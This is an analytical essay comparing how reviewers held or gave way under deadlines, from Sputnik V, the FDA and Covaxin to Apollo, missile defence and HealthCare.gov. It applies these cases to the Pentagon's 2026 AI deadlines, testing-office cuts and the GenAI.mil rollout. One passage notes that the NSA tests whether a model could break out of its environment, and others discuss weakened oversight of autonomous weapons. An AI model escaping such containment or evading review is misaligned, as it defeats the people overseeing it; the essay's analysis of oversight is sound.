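The day before the announcement, the Association of Clinical Trials Organizations, which represents organisations that run international trials in Russia, wrote to the health minister asking the government to wait. A deputy head of the state health watchdog replied that the association was "jumping to conclusions without knowing the results", as The Moscow Times' *Russia presses on with coronavirus vaccine registration despite safety concerns* (2020) reported. The minister was also responsible for the vaccine's developer, Gamaleya,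 which is part of the Health Ministry, according to Science News' *Here’s what we know about Russia’s unverified coronavirus vaccine*.

Russia aimed to be first, so this case is at least as much about rivalry between states as about a date. OSW's *Russia in the global ‘vaccine race’* (2020), an analysis from a Polish research centre, describes early registration as a point of honour for Moscow and an instrument of foreign policy. Officials also limited the risk in practice. The registration was temporary, and Firstpost's *Russia slow to administer Kremlin-approved Sputnik V vaccine* reports that a month later a spokesperson for Moscow's health department said only trial participants could get the vaccine there. The health minister attributed the slow start to training and cold storage.

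In the interim results of the large trial, Sputnik V was 91.6% effective against symptomatic illness. Some commentators told Baraniuk that this vindicated the decision to register it, but the result doesn't show that the decision was sound, because officials did not have it at the time. Officials registered a second vaccine, EpiVacCorona, in the same way that October.

Haste may also have made people less willing to take the vaccine. In an August 2020 poll cited by OSW, 52% of Russian doctors were wary of a vaccine developed quickly and tested too little, and only 24% were willing to take it. The general public was reluctant too, but Russians had long preferred Western medicines to Russian ones, so the early registration cannot explain all of this distrust.

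### How the FDA kept its two-month rule

President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election of 3 November 2020. The FDA planned to ask manufacturers to observe at least half of their volunteers for at least two months after the last dose. Stephen Hahn, the agency's commissioner, said his staff had chosen the period by studying when harmful effects of vaccines usually appear. The rule made authorisation before the election almost impossible.

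In 2022, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel led by Democrats, reconstructed the dispute from e-mails, text messages and an interview with Hahn. The FDA sent its draft guidance to the White House in September 2020. Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, and other officials objected to the two-month requirement, and the draft stayed there for weeks. White House officials argued that the rule could delay vaccines unreasonably, according to the Associated Press (2020).

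On 6 October, FDA staff published the same requirement by another route, in an appendix to the briefing papers for a public meeting of the agency's outside vaccine advisers. Hahn told the White House that the papers were coming but did not ask for permission. Later that day, Meadows called to say that the formal guidance was approved.

The FDA's legal position was weak. Its guidance was not binding (Roll Call, *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance*, 2020), and Peter Marks, the agency's top vaccine official, acknowledged that the health secretary could overrule any of its decisions (Levine and Taylor, *Top FDA official says would resign*, 2020). In August 2020, Marks had told government officials and company executives that he would resign if the administration pushed through an unproven vaccine.

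The agency's strongest protection was probably that it had told companies in the summer, while they were designing their large trials, what follow-up it expected. In September, nine of them publicly promised to apply only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The White House could pressure the FDA, but the companies held the data and decided when to apply. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who had joined Pfizer's board, said the fight over the guidance had remarkably little practical effect, according to BioPharma Dive.

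Delay was dangerous because more than a thousand Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 that November. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked and applied for authorisation on 20 November. The follow-up rule therefore delayed the application by at most about 11 days, unless Pfizer would have analysed its results sooner without it. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, a day after its advisers met in public. Meadows pressed Hahn hard that day and reportedly demanded his resignation if there was any delay, but Hahn had told him the evening before that the agency would go ahead.

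### The same agencies under less scrutiny

The FDA had been less firm in August. Trump reportedly wanted it to authorise convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients, by Friday 21 August, before the Republican convention opened the following Monday. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence that it worked was too weak, and the FDA had postponed its decision so it could collect more. It authorised plasma on Sunday 23 August.

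Hahn then told a press conference that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients. The 35% was a relative reduction in deaths, compared with patients who had received weaker plasma. If 10 in 100 would otherwise have died, a 35% reduction would save three or four. Hahn apologised the next day.

The date may have moved the plasma decision by only a few days, because some FDA officials had favoured authorisation before anyone at the White House complained, and doctors generally considered plasma safe. Still, the FDA had fewer allies than it would have in October. It had set no public standard of evidence for plasma in advance, and the planned application came from the government's own health department, so no company could withhold it.

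Indian reviewers gave way in January 2021 without a public deadline. On 1 January, the drug regulator's expert committee considered Bharat Biotech's vaccine, Covaxin, for emergency use. The company had by then enrolled 22,000 people in its large trial, and the committee saw evidence of safety and a strong immune response. But it noted that "efficacy is yet to be demonstrated", according to its minutes in CDSCO's *Recommendations of the SEC meeting to examine COVID-19 related proposals* (2021). It asked the company to recruit faster and consider analysing its early results.

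One day later, the same committee approved the vaccine. The Hindu found from the minutes that the company had presented "further updated data", which the minutes do not describe, and had cited the spread of a mutated virus. The committee restricted use to "clinical trial mode", in which everyone would receive the vaccine and doctors would watch for side effects. Without a comparison group, this could reveal some dangers but not properly show whether the vaccine worked.

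The Health Ministry kept the ten reviewers' names secret until 23 March, so the public could not judge who had changed their minds, according to Science Chronicle's *Health Ministry reveals the names of SEC members for COVID-19 vaccine approval* (2021). The ministry, the research council and Bharat Biotech all contributed to the plan for restricted use, according to the Ministry of Health & Family Welfare's *Restricted Use of COVAXIN Under Clinical Trial Mode* (2021). In 2022, The Wire reported that a Bharat Biotech director had told the news site STAT that "political pressure" had led the company to skip some steps. The ministry rejected STAT's report, and the company said that all the pressure had been internal, according to Deccan Herald's *Government junks claims of Covaxin approval due to political pressure*. The final trial results put Covaxin's efficacy at about 78%.

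Legal independence explains little of the difference between these decisions. The FDA, the Indian regulator and the Russian watchdog all answered to a health ministry or department, and the FDA had the same legal status in August as in October. Publicity helped in India in July and in the United States in October, but it did not stop the Russian registration. Outside support seems to have mattered most when the supporters could withhold something the government needed. American companies controlled the applications for their vaccines, and Indian hospitals controlled access to volunteers. The trial organisations that protested in Russia had no such control.

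### Apollo before and after the fire

In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. That deadline stayed the same throughout the Apollo programme, so it alone cannot explain why NASA's safety work was poor in January 1967 and much better two years later.

On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, and many ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The hatch opened inwards, and the crew needed at least 90 seconds to open it. Because the rocket contained no fuel, managers had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, and they had no rescue team standing by.

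NASA's review board found many signs of hurried work. The contractor had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders not carried out, and engineers issued 623 more afterwards, so the design was still changing at the time of the rehearsal. But the board did not blame the end-of-decade date. It concluded that the Apollo team had focused on the difficult problems of space travel and paid too little attention to ordinary crew safety. NASA had also flown its earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft with pure oxygen without a fire in flight, so its engineers had grown used to the danger, much as they later did with O-rings and foam.

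After the fire, NASA flew no astronauts for 21 months. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced flammable materials and protected the wiring. They also set fires in a full-scale model of the cabin, and the results helped persuade managers to use a mixture of 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen on the launch pad. A test can change a design in this way only if engineers run it early enough and managers are willing to act on it.

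NASA also changed who could alter the spacecraft. George Low, the new head of the spacecraft programme, chaired a board that had to approve every change. By his count, it met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969, considered 1,697 changes and accepted 1,341. Changes could no longer be made without someone asking how they affected the rest of the spacecraft. Congress also created an outside safety panel, but it could only advise.

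NASA could do all this partly because it had spare time and money. A draft of Kennedy's speech had named 1967 as the year of the landing, but NASA's leaders persuaded him to promise the end of the decade instead. Rebuilding the cabin also used time that the programme would have lost anyway, because the Saturn V Moon rocket did not fly until November 1967 and the lunar module was further behind. NASA's budget had peaked in 1966 at more than 4% of federal spending, and the factories and test stands it had paid for were ready to use. In the years before the loss of Columbia, NASA lacked both the money and the spare time.

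NASA still moved quickly after it became more cautious. In August 1968, managers decided to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December, on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V. On the rocket's previous flight, two engines had shut down early and the vehicle had shaken violently. A more cautious agency might have flown it again without a crew. But engineers had traced the faults and tested the repairs on the ground, and managers made the mission conditional on the success of Apollo 7. A ground test cannot reproduce everything that happens in flight, but managers had evidence that the risk had fallen, so the decision was not clearly corner-cutting. Two astronauts landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline.

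The comparison suggests that a fixed date and serious review can coexist. It can't show which change made the difference, because new managers, new rules and the shock of three deaths all came within a few months. The shock may have been essential, since a General Electric executive's 1966 letter to the previous head of the spacecraft programme about the danger of fire had led to no comparable redesign.

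### A missile defence that went on alert before its tests

On 17 December 2002, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would begin fielding a defence against long-range missiles in 2004. Its main weapon was an interceptor that would launch from a silo in Alaska or California and destroy an incoming warhead by colliding with it in space. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, which was developing the system, chose 30 September 2004 as the date to put it on alert.

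The agency had originally planned eight steps for the interceptor programme. It would show that the technology was mature, complete the design and test the whole system with production-quality parts before deciding to build and field it. To meet the president's date, it did these things at the same time. Interceptors arrived late, so flight tests slipped by at least ten months, but the fielding date did not move. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004), published five months before the deadline, reported that the agency had flight-tested none of the components in the form it was about to field. The auditors expected the system's effectiveness to be "largely unproven" when it went on alert.

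The auditors recommended independent operational testing of each version before soldiers had to rely on it. The Pentagon refused, saying that the law did not require such tests for systems still in development and that it would conduct them before full-rate production. The agency could therefore field a weapon without the test as long as the weapon was officially still in development. The Pentagon's test office could criticise this but not prevent it.

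Later tests revealed problems the agency had not found. The interceptor failed to leave its silo in interception tests in December 2004 and February 2005. After these failures the agency could not follow its approved test plan, according to the Pentagon test office's *Ground-Based Midcourse Defense (GMD)*. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) reported that the agency had fielded ten fewer interceptors than planned by the end of 2005 and had exceeded its cost goal for the whole missile defence system by about $1 billion. The agency's own audits had found unclear design requirements and poorly controlled design changes. The first successful interception since 2002 came in fiscal year 2006, according to GAO. Further tests failed in 2010 and 2013, and the system did not hit a target of intercontinental range until May 2017.

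The auditors attributed the change of method to time pressure, pointing out that the same agency followed its careful sequence for two weapons it did not have to field by 2004, the Airborne Laser and the Kinetic Energy Interceptor. All three programmes shared a director, a budget process and the same exemptions from normal Pentagon rules, so a general dislike of testing cannot easily explain the difference. The comparison isn't perfect, because the other two were at an earlier stage, and an agency can more easily be patient with a weapon that nobody expects soon. The Airborne Laser also ran $242 million over budget in fiscal year 2003 alone, so the careful sequence did not guarantee success.

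The United States had no defence against long-range missiles, and GAO's *Defense Management* (2006) records that the administration considered the need urgent after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Supporters of early fielding argued that a system that stopped some missiles was better than one that stopped none, that engineers could improve it while it was in service, and that interceptors in Alaska would make later tests more realistic. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* instead urged the agency to halt deployment until it had tested the system realistically.

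The value of partial protection depends partly on whether the interceptors fail independently. Suppose each has a 50% chance of hitting, and soldiers fire four at one warhead. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. But if there is also a 30% chance that all the interceptors share a fault that makes them useless, the chance of stopping the warhead falls to about 66%, and adding more interceptors can't raise it above 70%. Realistic tests are the best way to find shared faults, and the two launch failures suggest that such faults were a concern. Commanders who believe the 94% figure may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

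### HealthCare.gov and the date in the regulations

The Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, created online markets where people could compare and buy insurance. Fourteen states and the District of Columbia built their own websites. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, built HealthCare.gov for the other 36 states. HealthCare.gov was due to open on 1 October 2013.

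CMS needed a formal security authorisation before the website could handle personal data. Testers were supposed to examine its security controls beforehand, but they never had a complete version because developers were still writing the software. On 27 September, two CMS officials told the agency's head, Marilyn Tavenner, that the untested parts created a high risk. The chief information security officer, Teresa Fryer, had recommended against authorisation. Tavenner signed a six-month authorisation that day, on condition that a special team monitored the site and testers completed a full assessment within 60 to 90 days of the launch.

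CMS's chief information officer normally signed such authorisations, but Tavenner openly took responsibility for this one, and she was arguably the right person to accept such a large risk. But she was also responsible for opening the website on time, so if she had refused the authorisation, she would have had to explain the delay. By the definition used here, moving the full test to after the launch was corner-cutting, even though the conditions reduced the danger.

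The failure on 1 October had little to do with security. The site had about 250,000 simultaneous users, several times what CMS had expected, and most could not create an account. Six people enrolled on the first day. Contractors later told Congress that testing of the complete system began only about two weeks before the launch and that they would have preferred months. Shortly before the launch, the system failed a test with a few hundred simulated users. Testers finished the full security assessment in December and found no serious weaknesses unresolved. Hackers put malicious software on a test server in 2014, but investigators found no sign that they took personal data.

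The law let the health department choose when enrolment would start, and the department had written 1 October into its own regulations. Officials still defended the launch by pointing to the law. Insurance had to begin on 1 January 2014, insurers had set their prices, and a late opening would have given uninsured people less time to buy cover. But the department had postponed other parts of the programme, including the Spanish-language site and online enrolment for small businesses. A smaller or later opening would have been legal, though politically painful while Republicans in Congress were trying to stop the law.

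The state websites had the same opening date but different results, so the date did not determine the outcome. Kentucky's worked reasonably well from the start, and Connecticut's managers had dropped features months earlier to leave time for the rest. Oregon's website could not enrol people online, and those of Maryland and Massachusetts had severe problems. In 2016, the health department's inspector general considered the lack of clear leadership the most important cause of the federal failure. With nobody in charge of the whole project, officials did not recognise how bad the problems were in time to reduce its scope.

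HealthCare.gov recovered because enrolment lasted six months. A team of engineers had most of the site working by early December, and about eight million people had chosen plans through the federal and state markets by mid-April. Time lost after a launch is easier to make up when users can come back later. Coming back later would not have helped someone whose data had leaked, or whose city an untested interceptor had failed to protect.

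### What helped reviewers hold

Reviewers did best when they set out their standard before the pressure peaked. The FDA's two-month rule was in the companies' trial plans by the summer, so the White House had to argue for weakening it. In the plasma case, reviewers were still deciding how much evidence was enough when the president's date arrived.

The power to refuse was of little use to people who were also responsible for meeting the deadline. Tavenner could withhold an authorisation, and the head of the Missile Defense Agency could have waited for tests, but both had a date to meet. India's research council was promoting a vaccine it had helped to invent. The hospital ethics panels and the American vaccine companies could refuse without failing at their own jobs, and a hasty approval could have damaged the companies' reputations.

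Even when a reviewer is firm, the programme needs a way to absorb the delay. NASA had money and almost three years left before its deadline when it stopped flying in 1967, and Connecticut found time by building less. The Missile Defense Agency also fielded fewer interceptors than it had planned, but those it fielded were no better tested as a result.

Reviewers who hold can damage their own careers. Marks kept his job in 2020, but the Trump administration forced him out of the FDA in 2025, according to KFF Health News' *Biotech Industry Wary After Top FDA Vaccine Official Forced To Resign*. In his resignation letter, he blamed "misinformation and lies" from the health department. Officials who remember this may be less willing to threaten to resign next time.

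A few chosen cases can suggest the conditions under which reviewers hold or give way, but cannot measure their effect. These programmes are famous because something dramatic happened, so the comparison leaves out reviewers who gave way or won quietly. The eight decisions also differ in at least eight ways, so other explanations would fit equally well.

| Programme | Date | Review at stake | Who could say no | Result |
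|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covaxin, July 2020 | 15 August 2020 | All human trials | Hospital ethics panels; drug regulator | Council retreated; date passed |
| Covaxin, January 2021 | None announced | Proof of efficacy | Drug regulator, advised by a committee with secret members | Approved without the proof; later about 78% effective |
| Sputnik V | None fixed; aim to be first | Large trial | Health Ministry, which also oversaw the developer | Registered before the trial; later 91.6% effective |
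| US Covid-19 vaccines | 3 November 2020 election | Two months' follow-up | FDA; companies, by not applying | Rule held; first authorisation on 11 December |
| US convalescent plasma | 21 August 2020 | Evidence of efficacy | FDA | Authorised two days after the date |
| Apollo after the fire | End of 1969 | Redesign and new tests | NASA managers, including Low's board | 21 months without crewed flights; landing in July 1969 |
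| US missile defence | 30 September 2004 | Realistic tests before fielding | Pentagon leaders; test office could only advise | Fielded first; next two interception tests failed |
| HealthCare.gov | 1 October 2013 | Full security and system tests | Head of CMS, who also had to launch it | Opened on time; barely usable for two months |

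## The US Defense Department's AI deadlines and its weapons testers

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 set deadlines for AI projects and weakened the position of anyone who might delay them for testing. Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's main weapons testing office in May 2025. The department therefore has both deadlines and weak review, but it is hard to show that one caused the other.

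### How the memorandum could change a safety review

The seven Pace-Setting Projects had until 9 July to hold a first demonstration, run by each system's intended users. A demonstration shows that a system can work, usually in conditions its builders chose, whereas testers look for conditions in which it fails. The memorandum set no date for tests, so a team short of time had a reason to prepare for the demonstration first. But early users may find problems that developers would have missed, and Hegseth wanted their feedback "within days not years". A month of real use may be a better way to evaluate a program that drafts travel forms than a year of laboratory testing.

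The Department of War also told its Chief Digital and AI Office to measure "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle time" for every project and report the results monthly, but it defined neither term. In a speech that month, Hegseth gave the office 30 days to define them (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Any likely definition will count days, so a month of testing would make a project's figures worse, and finding a serious fault would not improve them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that managers will then put less effort into testing.

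Measures of use and "mission impact", which the memorandum also requires, could correct this a little, because troops will abandon a tool that plainly doesn't work. But they are less likely to notice mistakes such as a plausible source invented by a planning assistant, so a tool that makes them can keep its users and funding.

The Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) explains that the law requires weapons to go through field tests in realistic combat conditions, so the board can't waive those tests. But many other protections are only department policy. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires designers of autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The memorandum's wording seems to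 let the board waive parts of this directive, although nothing suggests that it has.

Even a board that grants few waivers could change how testers behave. Testers don't have to defend a requirement that everyone must meet, but if they expect a challenge at the next monthly meeting, they must decide which requirements are worth arguing for. The burden of proof shifts towards them, as it shifted to the engineers the evening before Challenger's launch. Hegseth's memorandum places no similar burden on those who want an exemption. It requires an official who refuses the AI office's request for data to justify the refusal within seven days, but it does not require the board to publish its waivers or give reasons for them.

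The memorandum also changes what reviewers look for. Previously, the department used "Responsible AI" to mean an approach to a system's safety and trustworthiness from design through use, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. In his January speech, Hegseth redefined the term as "objectively truthful" AI that the department employs securely and lawfully. He gave the AI office 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" and made them a primary criterion for buying models, but offered no method for measuring objectivity. Contracting officers could end up judging a model mainly by its answers to political questions, which are weak evidence of how well it does practical tasks such as reading a map. The "any lawful use" terms for suppliers also leave the department's own staff to manage more risks, including some that a company's usage rules might have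 limited.

Hegseth's statement that the risks of slowness outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" is a general answer to a question that depends on the system. Another month of testing is worthwhile if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the test finds a serious fault in time to fix it, H is the harm that the fault would have done, and C is the cost of going without the system for that month. Suppose C is $2 million. For a cheap drone, the test might have a 20% chance of finding a fault that would waste $1 million worth of drones. The expected benefit is $200,000, so the army should send the drones. For an AI agent that helps to choose targets, the test might have only a 5% chance of finding a fault, but one that would do $500 million worth of harm. The expected benefit is then $25 million, and the army should wait. These numbers are invented, but no single rule about speed could be right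 for both systems, and the Pace-Setting Projects include both drone swarms and battle-management agents.

### The case for speed

Hegseth regards military AI as a race and argues that troops should not have to work with models that are months or years old. Lopez reported that he said in January that the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks". He had made the same argument the previous November, according to Military Times (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That means accepting a greater chance of buying something that doesn't work so that fewer troops have to fight without something they need.

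In the war in Ukraine, a delay in approving AI navigation can mean that far fewer drones reach their targets. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, cites an estimate that the technology raises the share that do from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukraine has cut its testing and approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that the risk of failure did not worry his unit because "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

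American programmes have often been much slower. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 to meet an urgent need, and it flew a year later. The Pentagon cleared it for operations in 2019, after six years of development and assessment, and the Navy decided to give it up only five years later. A faster review would have given sailors more years of use, though accidents in 2020 grounded the whole fleet for months despite the long testing.

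Ukraine can test quickly because human pilots control its drones, which are cheap enough for a unit to throw away a bad model. Steckler thinks speed is harder to justify for systems that act on their own, since their mistakes are more serious and people still outperform them. He gives two American examples of haste that endangered troops: the M-16 rifle, which often failed in Vietnam, and untested body armour in the early 2000s. He wants the Pentagon's testing "modernized, not eliminated", with more money for test sites and for teams that attack a system to find its weaknesses.

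Haste can also cause delays. Lockheed, which built the missile defence system THAAD, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused years of failed tests. The army ordered the system in 1992, and troops first received it in 2008. In 2024, the captain of an American warship fighting Houthi forces postponed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler blames those doubts on a lack of doctrine and training, though good test results might also have eased them.

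Even if Hegseth's reasoning is right, the department needs staff who can tell useless requirements from essential ones. Steckler reports that it lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025, and with them knowledge in many specialities. The memorandum calls for officials to use more judgement about what to waive at a time when fewer of them have the experience to do so. It also treats oversight and speed as opposites, although an early test can prevent a much longer delay later.

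### The testing office before and after the cut

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983. Its staff oversee tests by the army, navy and air force and report independently on whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to stop any work the law did not require and to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Of the 126 posts, 106 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. By September the office was back up to 45.

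In June 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported on the effects.

| Civilian posts at DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
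| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The areas that GAO listed for May 2025 add up to only 89 posts, so the drop in each area is less certain than the drop in the total. Still, the office clearly did not lose capacity evenly. The cyber team is almost back to its former size, while the land warfare team has about a quarter of its earlier posts. Military Times reported that the office also closed a directorate whose subjects included emerging technologies, and that directorate might well have been responsible for new kinds of AI weapons.

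The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 budget year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, and some because the Pentagon had cancelled them or merged them with other programmes. The office removed others after deciding they no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8.

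The testing office's staff told GAO that they now had too many programmes, or ones in unfamiliar fields, which increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded faults. They were short of expertise in electronic warfare, the jamming of radio and navigation signals that can make a drone useless. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

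Oversight is weakest for the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route for buying weapons. By February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active projects on this route, according to Military Times, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in the 2024 budget year to oversee more of them. The route is outside the office's formal mandate, and staff feared that the armed services could use it to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. A project on this route might not need a waiver to skip a test. The Missile Defense Agency did something similar in 2004, when it fielded interceptors that were officially still in development.

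The auditors found a greater risk but did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. Employees who have just lost most of their colleagues may also be inclined to stress the harm. DOT&E's acting head, Carroll Quade, was more positive in the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), supporting faster fielding and writing that the office had kept its "objectivity and independence". Quade wanted to combine the tests that contractors, developers and military users now carry out separately, so that testers can find faults while they are still cheap to fix.

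Combining tests can save time without cutting corners, as long as the independent testers can still ask for a trial that the contractor would prefer to avoid. This may be harder with fewer people to plan trials and check the contractor's data. Quade's assurance is not strong evidence that they can still do it, since the office was reporting on itself to the secretary who had cut it. Congress had asked for a separate report on how the cuts affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations law, but DOT&E had not delivered it by May 2026.

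### Why the AI deadlines did not cause the cut

Hegseth cut the testing office more than seven months before he set the AI dates, so the dates can't have caused the cut. He justified it mainly on efficiency grounds, citing duplicated work and expected savings of $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed called the cut "reckless and damaging" amid concern about who would oversee Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence project.

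A wish for speed may explain both the cuts to the testing office and the later AI deadlines. In May 2025, Hegseth complained that the office's unnecessary functions were "affecting our ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems", according to Breaking Defense. If he cut the office because he saw testing as an obstacle, the Pentagon would have reviewed its weapons less thoroughly in 2026 even without the AI deadlines.

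The deadlines can still make the staff cut more harmful. An office with spare staff can lend testers to an urgent project, but one with 45 posts and 173 programmes has to take them off other work. The effect of a deadline on testing therefore depends on staffing decisions that someone else may have made long before.

The small group that oversees Responsible AI was also weak before the memorandum. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the group had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The department's working council on the subject did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Officials told the auditors that they had been busy with other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating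 its part of the department's 2022 plan, and the air force struggled to learn what other parts of the department were doing. The council had started to meet again by the time Hegseth signed his memorandum, which suggests that the memorandum's deadlines did not cause the gap.

### What the Pentagon had shown by July 2026

The most visible weapons demonstration came from Swarm Forge, the Pace-Setting Project for new ways of fighting with AI. In January 2026, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, towards a column of inflatable tanks, according to the Potomac Officers Club. The organisers must have planned at least part of this before the memorandum appeared. At the end of March, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon had asked companies to apply for a second event, called Crucible, planned for June. The June date was within the six-month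 limit and gave companies about three months' notice.

No results from the June event seem to be public. Even if they were, an attack on inflatable tanks would reveal little about how a swarm behaves when an enemy jams its signals or civilians are nearby. The department also has not published a list of what its Barrier Removal Board has waived, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the board has removed only duplicate forms or important tests.

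Much more is known about GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot service. It opened with Google's Gemini on 9 December 2025, a month before the memorandum made it a Pace-Setting Project, so the 9 July deadline did not hurry the launch. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that 80,000 staff were using commercial AI tools in December and 1.5 million by June. More than two million people used GenAI.mil in a single week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

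The department also reports large time savings. Michael said a report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time could now take five. An official said in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* that an army corps wrote a set of operations orders in about six weeks instead of nine to 12 months. The quality of this work is less certain, because the department can count users and hours much more easily than errors in an operations order. One team called its AI-written report the best it had produced in five years, but it was judging its own work.

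Some of the first users found faults. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) quotes a defence official who said that Gemini drew by default on stored web pages, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy". Users could turn this off, but the official said nobody had trained them to. Others did not know who could see their questions or whether Google would learn from them. Some thought the pop-up message announcing the service came from hackers. Google's representative pointed to a document on how the company selected its sources, but did not answer detailed questions.

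Opinions of the service varied. A senior army official called the model one of the best the military had offered, and an infantry corporal said it had helped him write procedures covering points he had not thought of. None of the users described a leak or an accident. By the spring, the service was better but still needed "clunky workarounds", a reviewer wrote in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*.

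The Department of War had promised free training for all staff and said that every tool on GenAI.mil was certified to handle sensitive unclassified information. Many people probably received the tool before any training. The certification covers how a system stores and processes data, not whether its answers are right, so the department could truthfully call the service secure while users found it unreliable. Launching with too little training may have been careless, but it isn't evidence of a deadline's effect, because the government had not publicly promised a launch date.

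### When the security reviewers took longer

The department missed dates for adding other chatbots. In January 2026, Hegseth said that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, would join GenAI.mil later that month. It arrived on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join too (OpenAI, 2026, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). In June, a department official expected it to launch in early July, but ChatGPT also arrived on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement.

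Security testing caused at least part of ChatGPT's delay. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for the model, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could get out. A former official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous". Both companies eventually received clearance for the most sensitive unclassified data.

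Here the reviewers seem to have resisted pressure from the deadline, at least on security. Commanders already take that type of risk seriously, and staff could use Gemini while the department waited. Neither company appears to have lost its place on the platform for being late. However, nobody has explained why Grok took seven months longer than Hegseth promised, and the delay may have had nothing to do with testing. A third model, Anthropic's Claude, was never added because the company and the department disagreed about the terms of use.

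The ChatGPT launch also gives an idea of what the 30-day limit for new models would require. Much of the 203 days went into building the environment, which the agencies will not have to repeat for every new version. But if they need several weeks to look for weaknesses in each version, they will have to test less, hire more people or miss the limit. The department has not said how long they spent on each part of the work.

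### Replicator and its deadline of August 2025

The Pentagon had set a strict deadline for autonomous weapons once before. In August 2023, under President Biden, it launched Replicator, a programme to deliver thousands of cheap drones and uncrewed boats within 18 to 24 months to counter China's military build-up. By the deadline in August 2025, troops had received hundreds of them, according to current and former officials quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*. A former director of the programme said that thousands more were on contract and still being built.

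Trials had also revealed serious faults, according to a September 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by DroneXL, a drone news site. An uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies drifted away after its steering failed, target-recognition software on such boats failed in a military exercise, and technical problems delayed the launch of an Anduril drone. The Pentagon had not found reliable software to command drones from several makers together, although this was central to the plan.

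Some of these facts suggest that the deadline weakened the checks before purchase. Officials considered about a dozen systems and selected three that were still in development. They learned only after buying BlackSea's boats that the boats lacked the range for the Pacific. Looking up a boat's range takes much less time than testing its software, so only an extreme deadline would have left no time for it. Two officials involved in Replicator gave Steckler another explanation, that a committee of the military branches chose the systems. Steckler adds that some officers on the committee may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well.

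Most of the drones that Replicator delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each. Steckler writes that limited initial testing had left the Switchblade unprepared for Russian jamming in Ukraine. Replicator's deadline could not have caused that limited testing, because the United States began to send Switchblades to Ukraine in 2022, a year before the programme existed. But the deadline may have encouraged officials to buy a weapon with known problems because a factory could supply it quickly.

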